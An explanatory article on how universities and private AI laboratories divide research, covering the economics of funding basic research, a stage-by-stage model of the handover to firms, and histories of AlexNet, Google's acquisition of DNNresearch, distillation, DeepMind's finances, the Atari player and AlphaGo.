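# How universities and private laboratories divide AI research, and what this does to the pace of progress

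## What universities and private laboratories each do in AI research

Universities and private laboratories do most AI research. Public grants, fees and gifts pay for most of the research by university staff and students. A private laboratory is a research organisation that a company owns, or that companies or investors mainly finance. The best-known are Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. People and ideas constantly move between universities and private laboratories. But private laboratories have far more money and compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models), are less willing to publish, and give managers more say over what researchers work on.

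Academics used to concentrate on basic research and teaching, and companies on applied research and products they could sell, according to *What should the roles of academia and industry be*, part of a 2021 report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford University. The report's panel of researchers thought this distinction had already eroded. Companies now build almost every leading model, while universities still write most of the papers. People disagree about whether this makes AI advance faster or more slowly, or mainly changes which problems get attention.

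### What each pays for, rewards and allows

The most detailed figures on research spending cover the United States and all fields of science together. *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026), from the US government's science statistics agency, NCSES, reports $138 billion for basic research, which seeks understanding without a particular use in mind. Applied research received $174 billion, and the remaining $625 billion went to experimental development, which turns knowledge into products and processes.

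Companies funded 75% of American research in 2024 and performed 77% of it, according to AAU, an association of American research universities. They kept 99% of their research money inside the business sector, so very little of it reached universities. Universities spend most of their research money on basic research, which received 63% of the total in fiscal 2024, according to Instrument Business Outlook's *New Report Details Higher Education Science R&D Spending*. ITIF's *Why University Research Is Crucial to US Competitiveness* (2025) reports that universities accounted for between 45% and 60% of all American basic research from 2003 to 2023, with business catching up quickly. The federal government remains the largest funder of basic research, according to FASEB's newsletter for biologists, *Washington Update*.

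In AI, companies account for an even larger share of spending. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research?* reports that US federal agencies spent or planned to spend $1.5 billion on AI in 2021, about what Google had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

University scientists get ahead by publishing first and collecting citations, which tend to bring prizes and promotion. Companies reward scientists for work the company can use, and may have good reason to keep the results to themselves. In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, the economists Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) treat who chooses the problem as the defining difference. University scientists choose their own projects and methods, while a firm's owner or manager makes those decisions and can overrule its scientists.

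### Why firms underfund basic research

The classic economic argument for public funding comes from papers by Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962). Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* treats invention as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Nobody can predict what an inquiry will find, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. Buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. They can also reproduce it at almost no cost.

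Patents solve only part of this problem. Arrow gave the example of a metal that elaborate tests show to be resistant to high heat. Another inventor who hears of this and examines chemically related metals is using the discovery, and in principle should pay for it. Everyone who benefits from the second inventor's findings should pay too, but no workable patent law could trace everyone who owes money.

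Arrow concluded that firms would invest too little in research of every kind, and that the shortfall would be worst for basic research because its output serves only as an input to other research. He thought a government or some other body indifferent to profit and loss would have to make up the difference. He also pointed out that nobody can rank the possible lines of work with much confidence at the start of an inquiry. It is therefore better to try many of them and share the results openly, which is hard to arrange among firms that guard their findings. In *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the US National Academies examined the economic case for public support of computing research and stressed that open research guides and complements companies' own research.

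This argument shows why someone should subsidise basic research, but not why a government should fund universities rather than companies. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) restated his 1959 answer that university researchers have stronger motives to publish openly, so public money buys more public knowledge at universities. By 2006 he also thought "market failure" was too narrow a frame, because explaining universities only by what firms do badly leaves out how scientific communities work and what universities are good at.

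Firms also carry out some basic research. Aghion and his co-authors cite a US National Science Foundation survey showing that private firms performed more than 22% of American basic research between 1993 and 1997. They take this as a sign that the link between how basic a piece of research is and how hard it is to profit from had become weak.

### A model of the handover from university to firm

Aghion and colleagues therefore looked for a reason to have universities even if a firm could patent everything. They modeled research as a chain of stages, each refining the idea from the one before. Nobody collects the prize, V, unless every stage succeeds.

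At each stage, a scientist studies the idea as developed so far and can then do one of two kinds of work. Practical work carries the idea forward with probability p. The alternative has no chance of carrying it forward, but the scientist may find it more interesting. The scientist prefers the practical work with probability α. Having to do the less attractive work gives the scientist a disutility of z, which represents the value of being free to choose.

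A university lets the scientist choose. It can therefore pay a base wage, R, but it gets useful work only a fraction α of the time. A firm can insist on the practical work, and has to pay R + (1 − α)z to make up for the occasions when the scientist would rather have done something else. If completing the stage leads to a next stage worth Π, the expected value of doing the work is:

- in a university, αpΠ − R
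- in a firm, pΠ − R − (1 − α)z

Subtracting the first from the second cancels the factor (1 − α). The stage belongs in a firm when pΠ > z, meaning the chance of success times the value of the next stage exceeds the value researchers place on their freedom.

For example, let p be 0.2, z be 5, R be 1 and α be 0.5. The university pays a wage of 1 and the firm pays 3.5. The value of each stage depends on the one after it, so the calculation starts with the prize and goes backwards.

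| Stage | Final prize of 100 | Final prize of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.2 × 100 = 20, above 5. Firm, worth 16.5 | 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, above 5. Firm, worth 196.5 |
| Last but one | 0.2 × 16.5 = 3.3, below 5. University, worth 0.65 | 0.2 × 196.5 = 39.3, above 5. Firm, worth 35.8 |
| Last but two | 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13, below 5. University, at a loss of 0.94 | 0.2 × 35.8 = 7.16, above 5. Firm, worth 3.66 |
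| Last but three | No value left to work towards | 0.2 × 3.66 = 0.73, below 5. University, at a loss of 0.63 |

With a prize of 100, the firm takes only the last stage. One stage earlier, it would lose 0.2, while a university would still make a small gain because its scientists cost less. With a prize of 1,000, the firm takes the last three stages. Any earlier stage loses money even in a university, so it goes ahead only if the funder is not looking for a return. The paper allows for such funders, since a government agency may have aims other than maximising value.

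The more a firm expects to earn from research, the earlier it gets involved. This would partly explain why companies took up AI research that universities used to do, since expected earnings from AI have risen enormously.

A firm can also step in too early for the general good. It will buy an idea as soon as it sees any profit at all, even if the idea would be worth more after another stage or two in a university. The paper has an example with eight stages, in which several scientists can work on each stage independently. Under the best plan the first three stages stay in universities and the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.078. If firms take over after the first stage, the probability drops to 0.044, because at company wages it pays to hire only about two scientists for the second stage. (The example flatters universities somewhat, since in it academic scientists cost nothing.)

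Research also loses variety when firms direct it. The "something else" that tempts a scientist may sometimes open up a new line of research. If that line is long, it would cost a firm more in wages than it is worth, so the firm will keep its scientists away from it however promising it looks. Aghion and his co-authors therefore expected an idea to lead to more varied research in a university than in a firm. Their evidence was thin. They cited a study of 49 venture-backed firms, only one of which ever changed its core business, and conceded that this was not a sharp test.

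The model depends on scientists accepting lower pay in return for freedom, and the evidence for this is better. Scott Stern studied new biology PhDs who held several job offers at once, which let him compare offers to the same person. Jobs that allowed people to pursue their own research, or encouraged them to publish, paid roughly 20% to 30% less. Aghion and his co-authors thought this understated the true pay gap, because scientists who would refuse company work at any wage would not appear in the data with company offers.

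Real firms are less strict than the firm in the model. Google and 3M, for instance, apparently gave certain employees a day a week for their own research. The paper covers such cases with a version of the model in which managers must spend effort to find out which work is useful, and let the scientist choose when they have not done so. That effort is worth more to managers when the payoff is closer, so a company's scientists have less freedom as a project nears the market. No company can credibly promise otherwise, but university administrators can, because they gain nothing by breaking the promise.

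### Why AI fits the theory badly

The theory holds only if research proceeds in order from basic work to a product. *Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context* (2026) traces the sharp distinction between basic and applied research largely to *Science: The Endless Frontier*, a 1945 report by the American science administrator Vannevar Bush, and describes the boundary as historically fluid.

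The political scientist Donald Stokes proposed the usual alternative in his book *Pasteur's Quadrant*. He asked separately whether a piece of research seeks fundamental understanding and whether it has a use in view. Niels Bohr studied the atom to understand it, with no use in view, while Thomas Edison developed useful inventions without seeking fundamental understanding. Louis Pasteur did both when he studied microbes to prevent disease and spoilage, and the quadrant of Stokes's diagram for such work is named after him.

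Nelson put computer science in Pasteur's quadrant, along with cancer research and engineering. He admitted that in 1959 he had been "partly captive" to the belief that basic researchers take little interest in applications. His own study of the transistor changed his mind. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley returned to the physics of semiconductors to explain how it worked, and this led to theoretical work and a Nobel Prize.

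Drug research comes much closer to an orderly chain, and Aghion and his co-authors introduce their model with a ten-stage drug project. In Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, an article for MIT's business school, the MIT researcher Neil Thompson describes a roughly even split in pharmaceuticals, where universities can look for new drug targets at a reasonable cost and companies have the resources for clinical trials. Thompson says AI is harder to divide, because anyone who wants to give ChatGPT a new function has to build on the entire existing model, which a company owns.

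AI ideas also become products unusually quickly. The Brookings article gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT. Google researchers published it in 2017 as basic research, and companies were using it in their models almost immediately. University inventions can reach the market just as fast. The AI100 panel observed that rented computing, free software libraries and pre-trained models had made it easier than ever to turn basic AI research into products. The Brookings article concludes that AI is unlikely to develop a tidy division in which universities do the basic research and companies commercialise it.

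In the model, a basic question in AI may lie one short step from a very large prize, in which case the rule pΠ > z places it in a firm. Compute creates a second difficulty. The basic model includes only wages as a research cost, so suppose that every stage also needs compute costing c, whoever does the work. The rule for choosing between university and firm stays the same, because both pay c. But for a university to afford a stage that a firm would turn down, αz must now exceed R + c, rather than just R. In the illustration αz is 2.5 and R is 1, so a compute bill above 1.5 per stage leaves the university with no stage that it can do both at a profit and better than a firm. A grant that covers the bill would restore its place. In practice, universities face harsher conditions than equal costs. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out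 that AI breakthroughs increasingly depend on company data and compute that universities cannot get on comparable terms.

The theory should still apply where compute is cheap or the payoff is distant. That covers much of AI research, including most mathematical theory and many small experiments.

### Who produces what

The best current counts are in the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Its model counts rely on a list of "notable" models kept by the research group Epoch AI. A model qualifies by advancing the state of the art, attracting many citations or having historical importance.

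Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 87 came from industry, five from collaborations between companies and universities, two from other organisations and one from a university. OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. From 2014 to 2025 Google produced 191, while the most productive universities, Tsinghua and Stanford, had 26 each. These numbers are good evidence of who builds leading finished models, although they are not a full count because Epoch AI picks the models by hand. They measure only the last stage of the chain, since each model is credited to the organisations of the people who introduced it, whoever invented the methods inside it.

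Academia produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, government institutions 12.4% and industry 11.5%. The total was about 258,000, with a minor conference paper counting the same as the transformer paper. The database covers only English-language work, and the percentages leave out publications with no known author affiliation. That gap could be large, since 39.3% of publications in the same year's breakdown by country had no known country. The count still shows that most published AI research comes from universities, but it omits work that companies never publish.

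Stanford HAI examined the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year. Academia had the most in every year, while industry had 17 in 2021, 19 in 2022 and only six in 2024. The drop may partly reflect a sharp loss of scientific influence among companies, but the industry count excludes papers written with universities, which go into a separate category. Google alone contributed to seven of the top 100 for 2024, so at least one of those must have been a joint paper. Companies could be publishing less of their best research or publishing more of it with academic partners, or academics could be writing more of what others want to cite, and the count cannot distinguish between these explanations. The newest list may also change as citations accumulate.

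Developers have become less open about how they train their models. In 2025 they released 80 of the 95 notable models without the training code, the software that produces a model from its data, and made the code open source for only four. In 2020 these two groups were about the same size. Without the code, and often without details of the data, outsiders can seldom repeat the training or check what the developers report about it, though they may still be able to use the model. The most common form of release in 2025 was access through an interface to the developer's own servers, with 45 models. The second most common was unrestricted open weights, which anyone may download, change and pass on. A university group can study and adapt an open-weight model even when it cannot reproduce the company's training.

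## Deep learning before and after 2012: a university method bought by a company

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. A neural network consists of simple computing units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight, and training adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers on a large set of examples. University researchers did most of the early work, and for about 25 years companies found few uses for it. In 2012, a professor and two graduate students at the University of Toronto won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. Google bought their company in March 2013.

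### Backpropagation and the lean years

Backpropagation is the standard way to work out how to change a network's weights, which can number in the millions, after it makes a mistake. A formula first measures the error, E, in the network's output. Backpropagation then works from the last layer to the first, using the chain rule of calculus to find ∂E/∂w for every weight w, which is how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Training then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, replacing w with w − η ∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all the weights, so the method remains practical for very large networks.

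David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the best-known account of backpropagation in 1986. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, place their work at the University of California, San Diego, and Carnegie Mellon University. Others had found the method too. In a 2017 reprint of their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the winners of the 2012 ImageNet contest, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, cite Paul Werbos's work of 1974, a 1976 paper on rounding errors by Seppo Linnainmaa, and a 1985 paper by the French researcher Yann LeCun.

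Backpropagation handled a variety of tasks well, but researchers struggled to train networks with many layers, which should have given the best results. Many concluded that deep networks could not learn from random starting weights. Krizhevsky and his co-authors thought instead that the networks had needed far more labelled data and computation. In slides from *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, Hinton sums up the 1980s as "lots of hype plus a few real applications". In the 1990s researchers turned to other machine learning methods, which suited the modest datasets of the time.

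One of the real applications came from a company, Bell Laboratories, where LeCun and his colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits. They published the result in 1990, and banks later used the network's successors to read cheques. Their design, the convolutional network, won in 2012. It had a forerunner in Kunihiko Fukushima's work at the laboratories of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster. But the research did not stay at Bell Labs. The lab's owner, AT&T, broke itself up in the 1990s, and by 2003 LeCun was a professor at New York University.

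Hinton's support came mainly from Canadian public bodies. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that governments largely fund, reports that he moved to Toronto in 1987 partly because it had offered him a fellowship. He also disliked that the Department of Defense paid for most AI research in the United States, according to Toronto Life. Canada's research council for science and engineering, NSERC, funded his work from 1986 to 2017.

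In 2004 CIFAR agreed to start a programme on neural networks that Hinton had proposed with Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others, and committed about $10 million to it over ten years. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) lists LeCun and Andrew Ng among the early members and describes the first summer school, held in 2005 with 28 students. Hinton led the programme for a decade. It is now called *Learning in Machines & Brains* and, according to CIFAR's page on it, has been renewed four times, most recently in 2025. These are CIFAR's own accounts of its greatest success, but the dates show steady support for people whose field was out of fashion. As late as about 2012, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group on the grounds that a neural network offered no insight into how to design a vision system.

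### ImageNet

The data that deep networks had lacked came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University built with her colleagues. Most earlier collections held tens of thousands of images. Li's team gathered more than 15 million from the web, in roughly 22,000 categories, and had people label them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

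ImageNet was a public good in the economist's sense, since one group's use of the images took nothing away from anyone else's. Arrow's argument about information applies closely here. A company that had paid for millions of labels would have had good reason to keep them from its competitors, and Google later kept its own large image datasets private. Li's group had more to gain from letting other researchers use the collection.

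From 2010 the organisers also ran a yearly contest on a subset of about 1,000 categories, with 1.2 million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 150,000 for testing. A program could name five possible categories for each test image, and its "top-5 error" was the share of images for which all five were wrong. In 2012 the organisers kept the test labels secret, so entrants could not tune their programs to the answers. This made it easy for a company to see which method worked best without trusting entrants' descriptions of their own systems.

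### How AlexNet worked

Most vision researchers in 2012 believed that people had to design a vision system by hand, using a detailed understanding of the task. The runner-up in that year's contest combined several classifiers that relied on hand-designed image features. The Toronto team's network, now known as AlexNet after Krizhevsky, learned its features from the training images. It had eight layers of weights, 650,000 units and 60 million parameters.

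AlexNet's first five layers were convolutional. In a convolutional layer, a small filter slides across the image and applies the same weights at each position, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner detects it everywhere. The first layer had 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, for a total of 11 × 11 × 3 × 96 = 34,848 weights. A fully connected layer, in which every unit has its own weight for every input, would have needed about 44 billion weights for the same 150,528 inputs and 290,400 outputs.

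AlexNet used rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which train quickly. Older networks often passed each unit's input x through the function tanh(x), which flattens out when x is large in either direction. Where the curve is flat, its slope is close to zero, so backpropagation barely changes the weights. A ReLU outputs max(0, x), which has a constant slope for every positive input. In a test on a smaller set of images, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached a 25% training error six times faster than the same network with tanh.

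With 60 million parameters and 1.2 million training images, the network could easily have memorised the images without learning anything that applied to new ones. The team reduced this risk in two main ways. They trained on randomly placed crops of each image and on their mirror images, which multiplied the training set by 2,048, although the copies were very similar. They also used dropout, which Hinton's group had recently introduced. At each training step, dropout switches off each unit in certain layers with probability one half. Units therefore can't rely on particular other units, so each has to learn something useful in many combinations. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed.

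Krizhevsky trained the network on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, a model sold for video games. Each had three gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so he put half the filters on each card and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days.

AlexNet won with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on the full ImageNet collection. A single network trained only on the contest's images had an error of 18.2%, which would still have won by eight percentage points.

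The cards cost about $500 each at launch, so the hardware for one network cost roughly $1,000. Krizhevsky ran them in his bedroom at his parents' house, according to *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, TeamDay's summary of a 2025 conversation. Hinton joked in that conversation that the parents had paid for the electricity. The $1,000 excludes salaries, unsuccessful runs and the far larger effort of labelling ImageNet. Even so, a graduate student could run a leading-edge experiment without asking for a budget.

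The team also reported that all their experiments suggested the results would improve without any new ideas, given faster graphics cards and bigger datasets. Large companies were well placed to supply both.

### The auction

Baidu, the Chinese internet company, made the first offer, of $12 million. Hinton and his students turned it down, consulted lawyers and decided to hold an auction. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the bidding from documents and interviews. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, then a young London start-up, took part. DeepMind soon left. Microsoft dropped out after the price passed $30 million, came back at $37 million and dropped out again. At $44 million the three sellers stopped the auction while bids were still rising, because they wanted to work for Google.

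Their company, DNNresearch, was founded only in 2012. Hinton explained, in TeamDay's summary, that a company pays about ten times as much to buy another company as it would offer in salaries. The AlexNet paper and the team's code were already public, so the bidders were paying for the three people. Very few others knew how to train large networks well, and much of that skill lay in choices that a paper covers only briefly, such as when to lower the step size by hand. The price came to almost $15 million per person. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, treat the sale as an early sign of companies' growing role in leading AI research.

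Hinton wanted computing power as well as money. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, told MIT Technology Review that the company had asked Hinton whether he would like to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's. Hinton told AFP, in *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013), that he wanted to "see what we can do with very large-scale computation".

The University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013) announced that Hinton would divide his time between the university and Google, and that the deal would support his graduate students while protecting their academic freedom. Google had just given his group $600,000 for research on neural networks. Hemmadi (2025) reported that in December 2025 Google donated half of the $20 million budget for a new research group at Toronto, led by a professor whose chair will be named after Hinton.

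### Distillation: from Cornell to Google

Hinton's work on distillation at Google shows what a company could add to an idea from a university. Large networks, and groups of networks whose outputs are combined, give good answers but are slow and need a lot of computing power, which is a problem on a phone. Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". Researchers at Cornell University first showed in 2006 that a small model trained this way could achieve much of the performance of a large collection of models.

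Hinton's group published its version in 2015. A network that classifies images gives each category i a score zᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities. The group divided the scores by a number T, called the temperature, before doing so:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a teacher model scores a photograph of a dog 10 for "dog", 6 for "wolf" and 0 for "car". At the usual temperature of 1, these scores become probabilities of 98.2%, 1.8% and almost zero, so the student model learns little more than the label "dog". At a temperature of 4, the probabilities are 69%, 25% and 6%, so the student also learns that this dog looks much more like a wolf than a car. It gets this kind of information from every training image.

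Yue (2023), in *I, Google*, uses distillation to illustrate what researchers gain and give up by working with a company. Google had speech and image datasets that outsiders could not use, and the machines to train on them, which let Hinton's group apply the method to neural networks at large scale. The company also had a reason to want smaller models, since a model must be efficient to run on a mobile phone. But the work directly continued Hinton's academic research, so in this case the company's interests did not divert him from his own.

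A conference rejected the paper, perhaps because its reviewers thought it too narrow. The group posted it online anyway, and by May 2023 it had more than 14,000 citations. The nine-year gap after the Cornell work suggests that Google's resources made a difference, though a university group with similar data and machines might have done the same. Other researchers could not repeat the experiments on Google's private data, but because Google had let its staff publish the method, they could use it on their own models with few resources.

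### Would companies have kept the idea alive?

Hinton credits public funding of basic research. In the University of Toronto's *In his words Geoffrey Hinton reflects on his Nobel Prize win*, he says all these advances in neural networks came from "basic curiosity-driven research" and not from heavy spending on applied problems. The stronger claim that only universities would have kept neural network research going is harder to defend.

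Bell Labs is a counterexample for the early years, since it produced both the central design and a commercial use for it. Companies had also begun to adopt deep learning before AlexNet. *How We Finally Taught Machines to Think*, in The Walrus, reports that Toronto researchers used backpropagation to greatly improve speech recognition in 2009, and that the technology soon reached Android phones. A 2013 news article, reproduced in the slides of a Microsoft research talk (Microsoft, 2017), describes Google software that had learned the previous year to recognise cats from YouTube stills, and a Microsoft system that translated spoken English into Mandarin. Google also had its own enthusiasts, including Jeff Dean, who supervised Hinton when he arrived and had written his undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training neural networks on many processors at once (Jacobs, 2025, *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff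 Dean in Conversation*). The speech results alone would probably have kept companies interested after 2009, even without the ImageNet contest.

The claim is strongest for roughly the mid-1990s to 2009, when the commercial case was weak and the leading researchers mostly worked at universities and public institutes. Even then, the idea did not depend on Toronto or on Canadian money. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group at a Swiss university institute had worked on neural networks since 1989, according to USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars*. By 2011 it had published fast convolutional networks for classifying images, and Krizhevsky and his co-authors noted that their two-card design somewhat resembled the Swiss one. If Hinton's group had given up, another university group would quite likely have won the contest a year or two later.

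This is also a story people tell because it ended well. Public funders have supported many other unfashionable ideas for decades without such a result, and most of those have no written history. The case is therefore weak evidence of how often patient funding succeeds, but it does support Arrow's argument for backing many lines of research at once.

The timing fits the model of Aghion and his co-authors quite well. For years, the expected payoff from another step in neural network research was too small for most companies to pay researchers to give up their freedom. Universities could afford to continue because academic wages were modest and compute cost very little. Liang and colleagues find that academics still produced most of the leading models around 2012.

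AlexNet then quickly raised the expected payoff and showed that the next improvements would come from larger machines and more data. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were soon using deep networks widely. By 2015 researchers had cut the error on ImageNet by a further factor of three, and the two papers that Krizhevsky and his co-authors cite for this came from Microsoft and Google.

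## DeepMind: an academic style of research paid for by a company

DeepMind is a private laboratory in London that Google has owned since 2014. For about nine years Google let it run much like a rich university institute. Its researchers spent years on problems with no obvious commercial use, such as the board game Go, and published the results in *Nature* and *Science*. Since 2023 Google has steered the laboratory towards Gemini, its family of commercial AI models, and managers have become stricter about what researchers may publish.

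### A university institute inside Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in September 2010. Hassabis had designed video games before taking a PhD in cognitive neuroscience at University College London (UCL). He met Legg at UCL's Gatsby Unit, a centre for research on how brains compute. Legg had moved there from the Swiss institute where Schmidhuber worked. Suleyman had left Oxford without a degree. Private investors paid for DeepMind's first three years.

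Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for £400 million, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google’s DeepMind swallows £1.1bn in funding as losses mount* (2020). Sifted reported that the idea at first was for staff to do research without having to make money. DeepMind picked a few hard problems and gave each project a clear goal. It chose to predict the shapes of proteins because it could tell clearly whether it had succeeded, John Moult says in Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*. Moult, a University of Maryland biologist, co-founded the main contest for these predictions.

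DeepMind recruited many people with new PhDs, and it let some professors keep their university posts, which is called dual affiliation. In 2014 it hired all seven founders of two Oxford spin-off companies, three of whom stayed on as part-time Oxford professors. In 2017 it opened an office in Edmonton led by three professors who kept their positions at the University of Alberta. It also paid for named professorships at Cambridge, Oxford and UCL.

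### What it cost Google

DeepMind lost £302 million in 2017 and £470 million in 2018, according to City AM's *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts*. In 2019 it lost another £477 million, and Google waived a loan of £1.1 billion. That year it spent £468 million on staff and related costs and had around 1,000 employees, according to The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*. That is roughly £468,000 per employee, though the average salary was lower because the total includes related costs.

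In the model of Aghion and his co-authors, scientists accept lower pay in return for freedom. DeepMind's scientists had both good pay and freedom. A company can afford that only if its owner is very rich and either expects an enormous reward or does not insist on an early return. Google's cash flow let DeepMind's scientists do blue-sky research without worrying much about revenue, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), an article about Sebastian Mallaby's book on the laboratory.

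In 2020 DeepMind reported its first profit, and its turnover more than tripled.

| Year | Turnover (£ million) | Profit or loss (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 103 | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | 44 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 102 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 61 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 174 |

DeepMind's profits show little about whether its research pays for itself, because its revenue comes from within its own corporate group. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 explains that other companies in the group owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, pay it for research and development at a price that includes a margin. Staff and related costs had risen to £1,012 million by 2024, out of total expenses of £1,114 million. DeepMind's own equipment and furniture were worth only £176,000, because the computers belong to other parts of Google, and the accounts give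 no separate figure for compute.

DeepMind's expenses in 2021 were £1,254 million, according to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), or about $1.7 billion at that year's average exchange rate. This was slightly more than the US federal government's non-defence budget for AI research that year, $1.5 billion, which had to cover research across the country. DeepMind gave £5.5 million in academic donations and sponsorships in 2021, less than half a percent of its expenses.

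### The Atari player

DeepMind's first well-known result was a program that learned to play video games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. The team posted a paper on seven games in December 2013, just before Google bought the company, and published a study of 49 games in *Nature* in 2015.

The program learned by reinforcement learning, without being shown good moves. It received only the screen's pixels and the score, and had to find out which joystick movements raised the score. The underlying method was Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 PhD thesis at Cambridge. Q(s, a) is the total reward a player can expect after taking action a in situation s and then playing as well as possible, with later rewards counting for slightly less. A player who knew Q would only have to pick the action with the highest value.

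The program starts with poor guesses for Q and corrects them as it plays. After each move it compares its guess for Q(s, a) with a target:

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the move earned, s′ is the new situation, and γ, which was 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the program is playing Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and estimates that moving left is worth 5. The move earns 1 point, and the best action in the new situation also has an estimated value of 5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, which is 0.95 above the first estimate, so the program raises that estimate a little.

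Early Q-learning programs kept their guesses in a table, with an entry for each combination of situation and action. Atari games have far too many possible screens for such a table, so DeepMind used a convolutional network that took in the last four frames and produced a value for each possible action. Backpropagation adjusted the network's weights to bring each guess closer to its target.

Neural networks had often failed to learn this way, for two reasons. Successive frames are nearly identical, so the network keeps learning from the same few situations and forgets others. The targets also depend on the network itself, so every correction moves them. DeepMind dealt with the first problem by storing the last million frames of play and training on random samples from them, a technique Long-Ji Lin had developed at Carnegie Mellon University around 1992. It dealt with the second by calculating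 the targets with a copy of the network that it updated only occasionally. On Breakout, the program scored 317 with both remedies, 241 with stored frames alone, 10 with the copied network alone and 3 with neither.

The program used the same design and settings for every game, and it reached at least 75% of a professional games tester's score in 29 of the 49. It scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points.

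Most of the parts of DeepMind's Atari system came from universities. The University of Alberta had built the software that turned Atari games into a standard test, and Martin Riedmiller had combined Q-learning with neural networks at a German university in 2005. Companies had contributed too. The convolutional network came from Bell Labs, and an IBM researcher had trained a neural network to play backgammon by reinforcement learning in the early 1990s. DeepMind found a combination that stayed stable and worked on dozens of games.

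Training on one game took about eight days on a single graphics card, which a university group could easily have afforded. A company's money mattered more for assembling the team. Volodymyr Mnih, the first author, had studied under Hinton in Toronto, Koray Kavukcuoglu had studied under LeCun in New York, and David Silver and Marc Bellemare had come from the reinforcement learning group in Alberta. The *Nature* paper had 19 authors, and a university would have found it hard to keep so many people on one project, partly because each PhD student needs their own thesis.

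### AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround territory. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. It is also hard to tell from a position who is winning. AlphaGo, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in January 2016, used one neural network to choose which moves to examine and another to estimate who was winning.

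The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. DeepMind first trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players on an internet server, until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and the team adjusted its weights to make winning moves more likely. The improved network beat the original in 80% of their games.

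The value network estimates who will win from a given position. When DeepMind trained it on whole games, it memorised their results, because neighbouring positions differ by only one stone and share the same winner. The team therefore generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each.

A tree search combined the two. For each move a in a position s, the search keeps track of how often it has tried the move, N, and the average result, Q, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. It also has the probability P from the policy network. It next explores the move with the highest value of:

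Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √(total tries) / (1 + N(s, a))

The second term is a bonus for moves that look promising but that the search has rarely tried. For example, suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 tries in total. Move A has a probability of 0.5, and the search has tried it 60 times with an average result of 0.55. Its bonus is 0.5 × 10 / 61 = 0.08, for a total of 0.63. Move B has a probability of 0.2 and an average result of 0.50, but the search has tried it four times. Its bonus is 0.2 × 10 / 5 = 0.40, for a total of 0.90, so the search tries B next.

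When AlphaGo reached a new position, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game played to the end. It used this average to update Q for every move leading to that position. When its time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often.

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

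University researchers had developed the search method that AlphaGo used. Rémi Coulom of the University of Lille introduced Monte Carlo tree search in 2006, and David Silver had written his PhD in Alberta on reinforcement learning in Go. In 2014, two researchers at the University of Edinburgh trained a network that predicted expert moves 44% of the time. Training such a network was also the first step in DeepMind's approach, but the Edinburgh researchers had far fewer resources.

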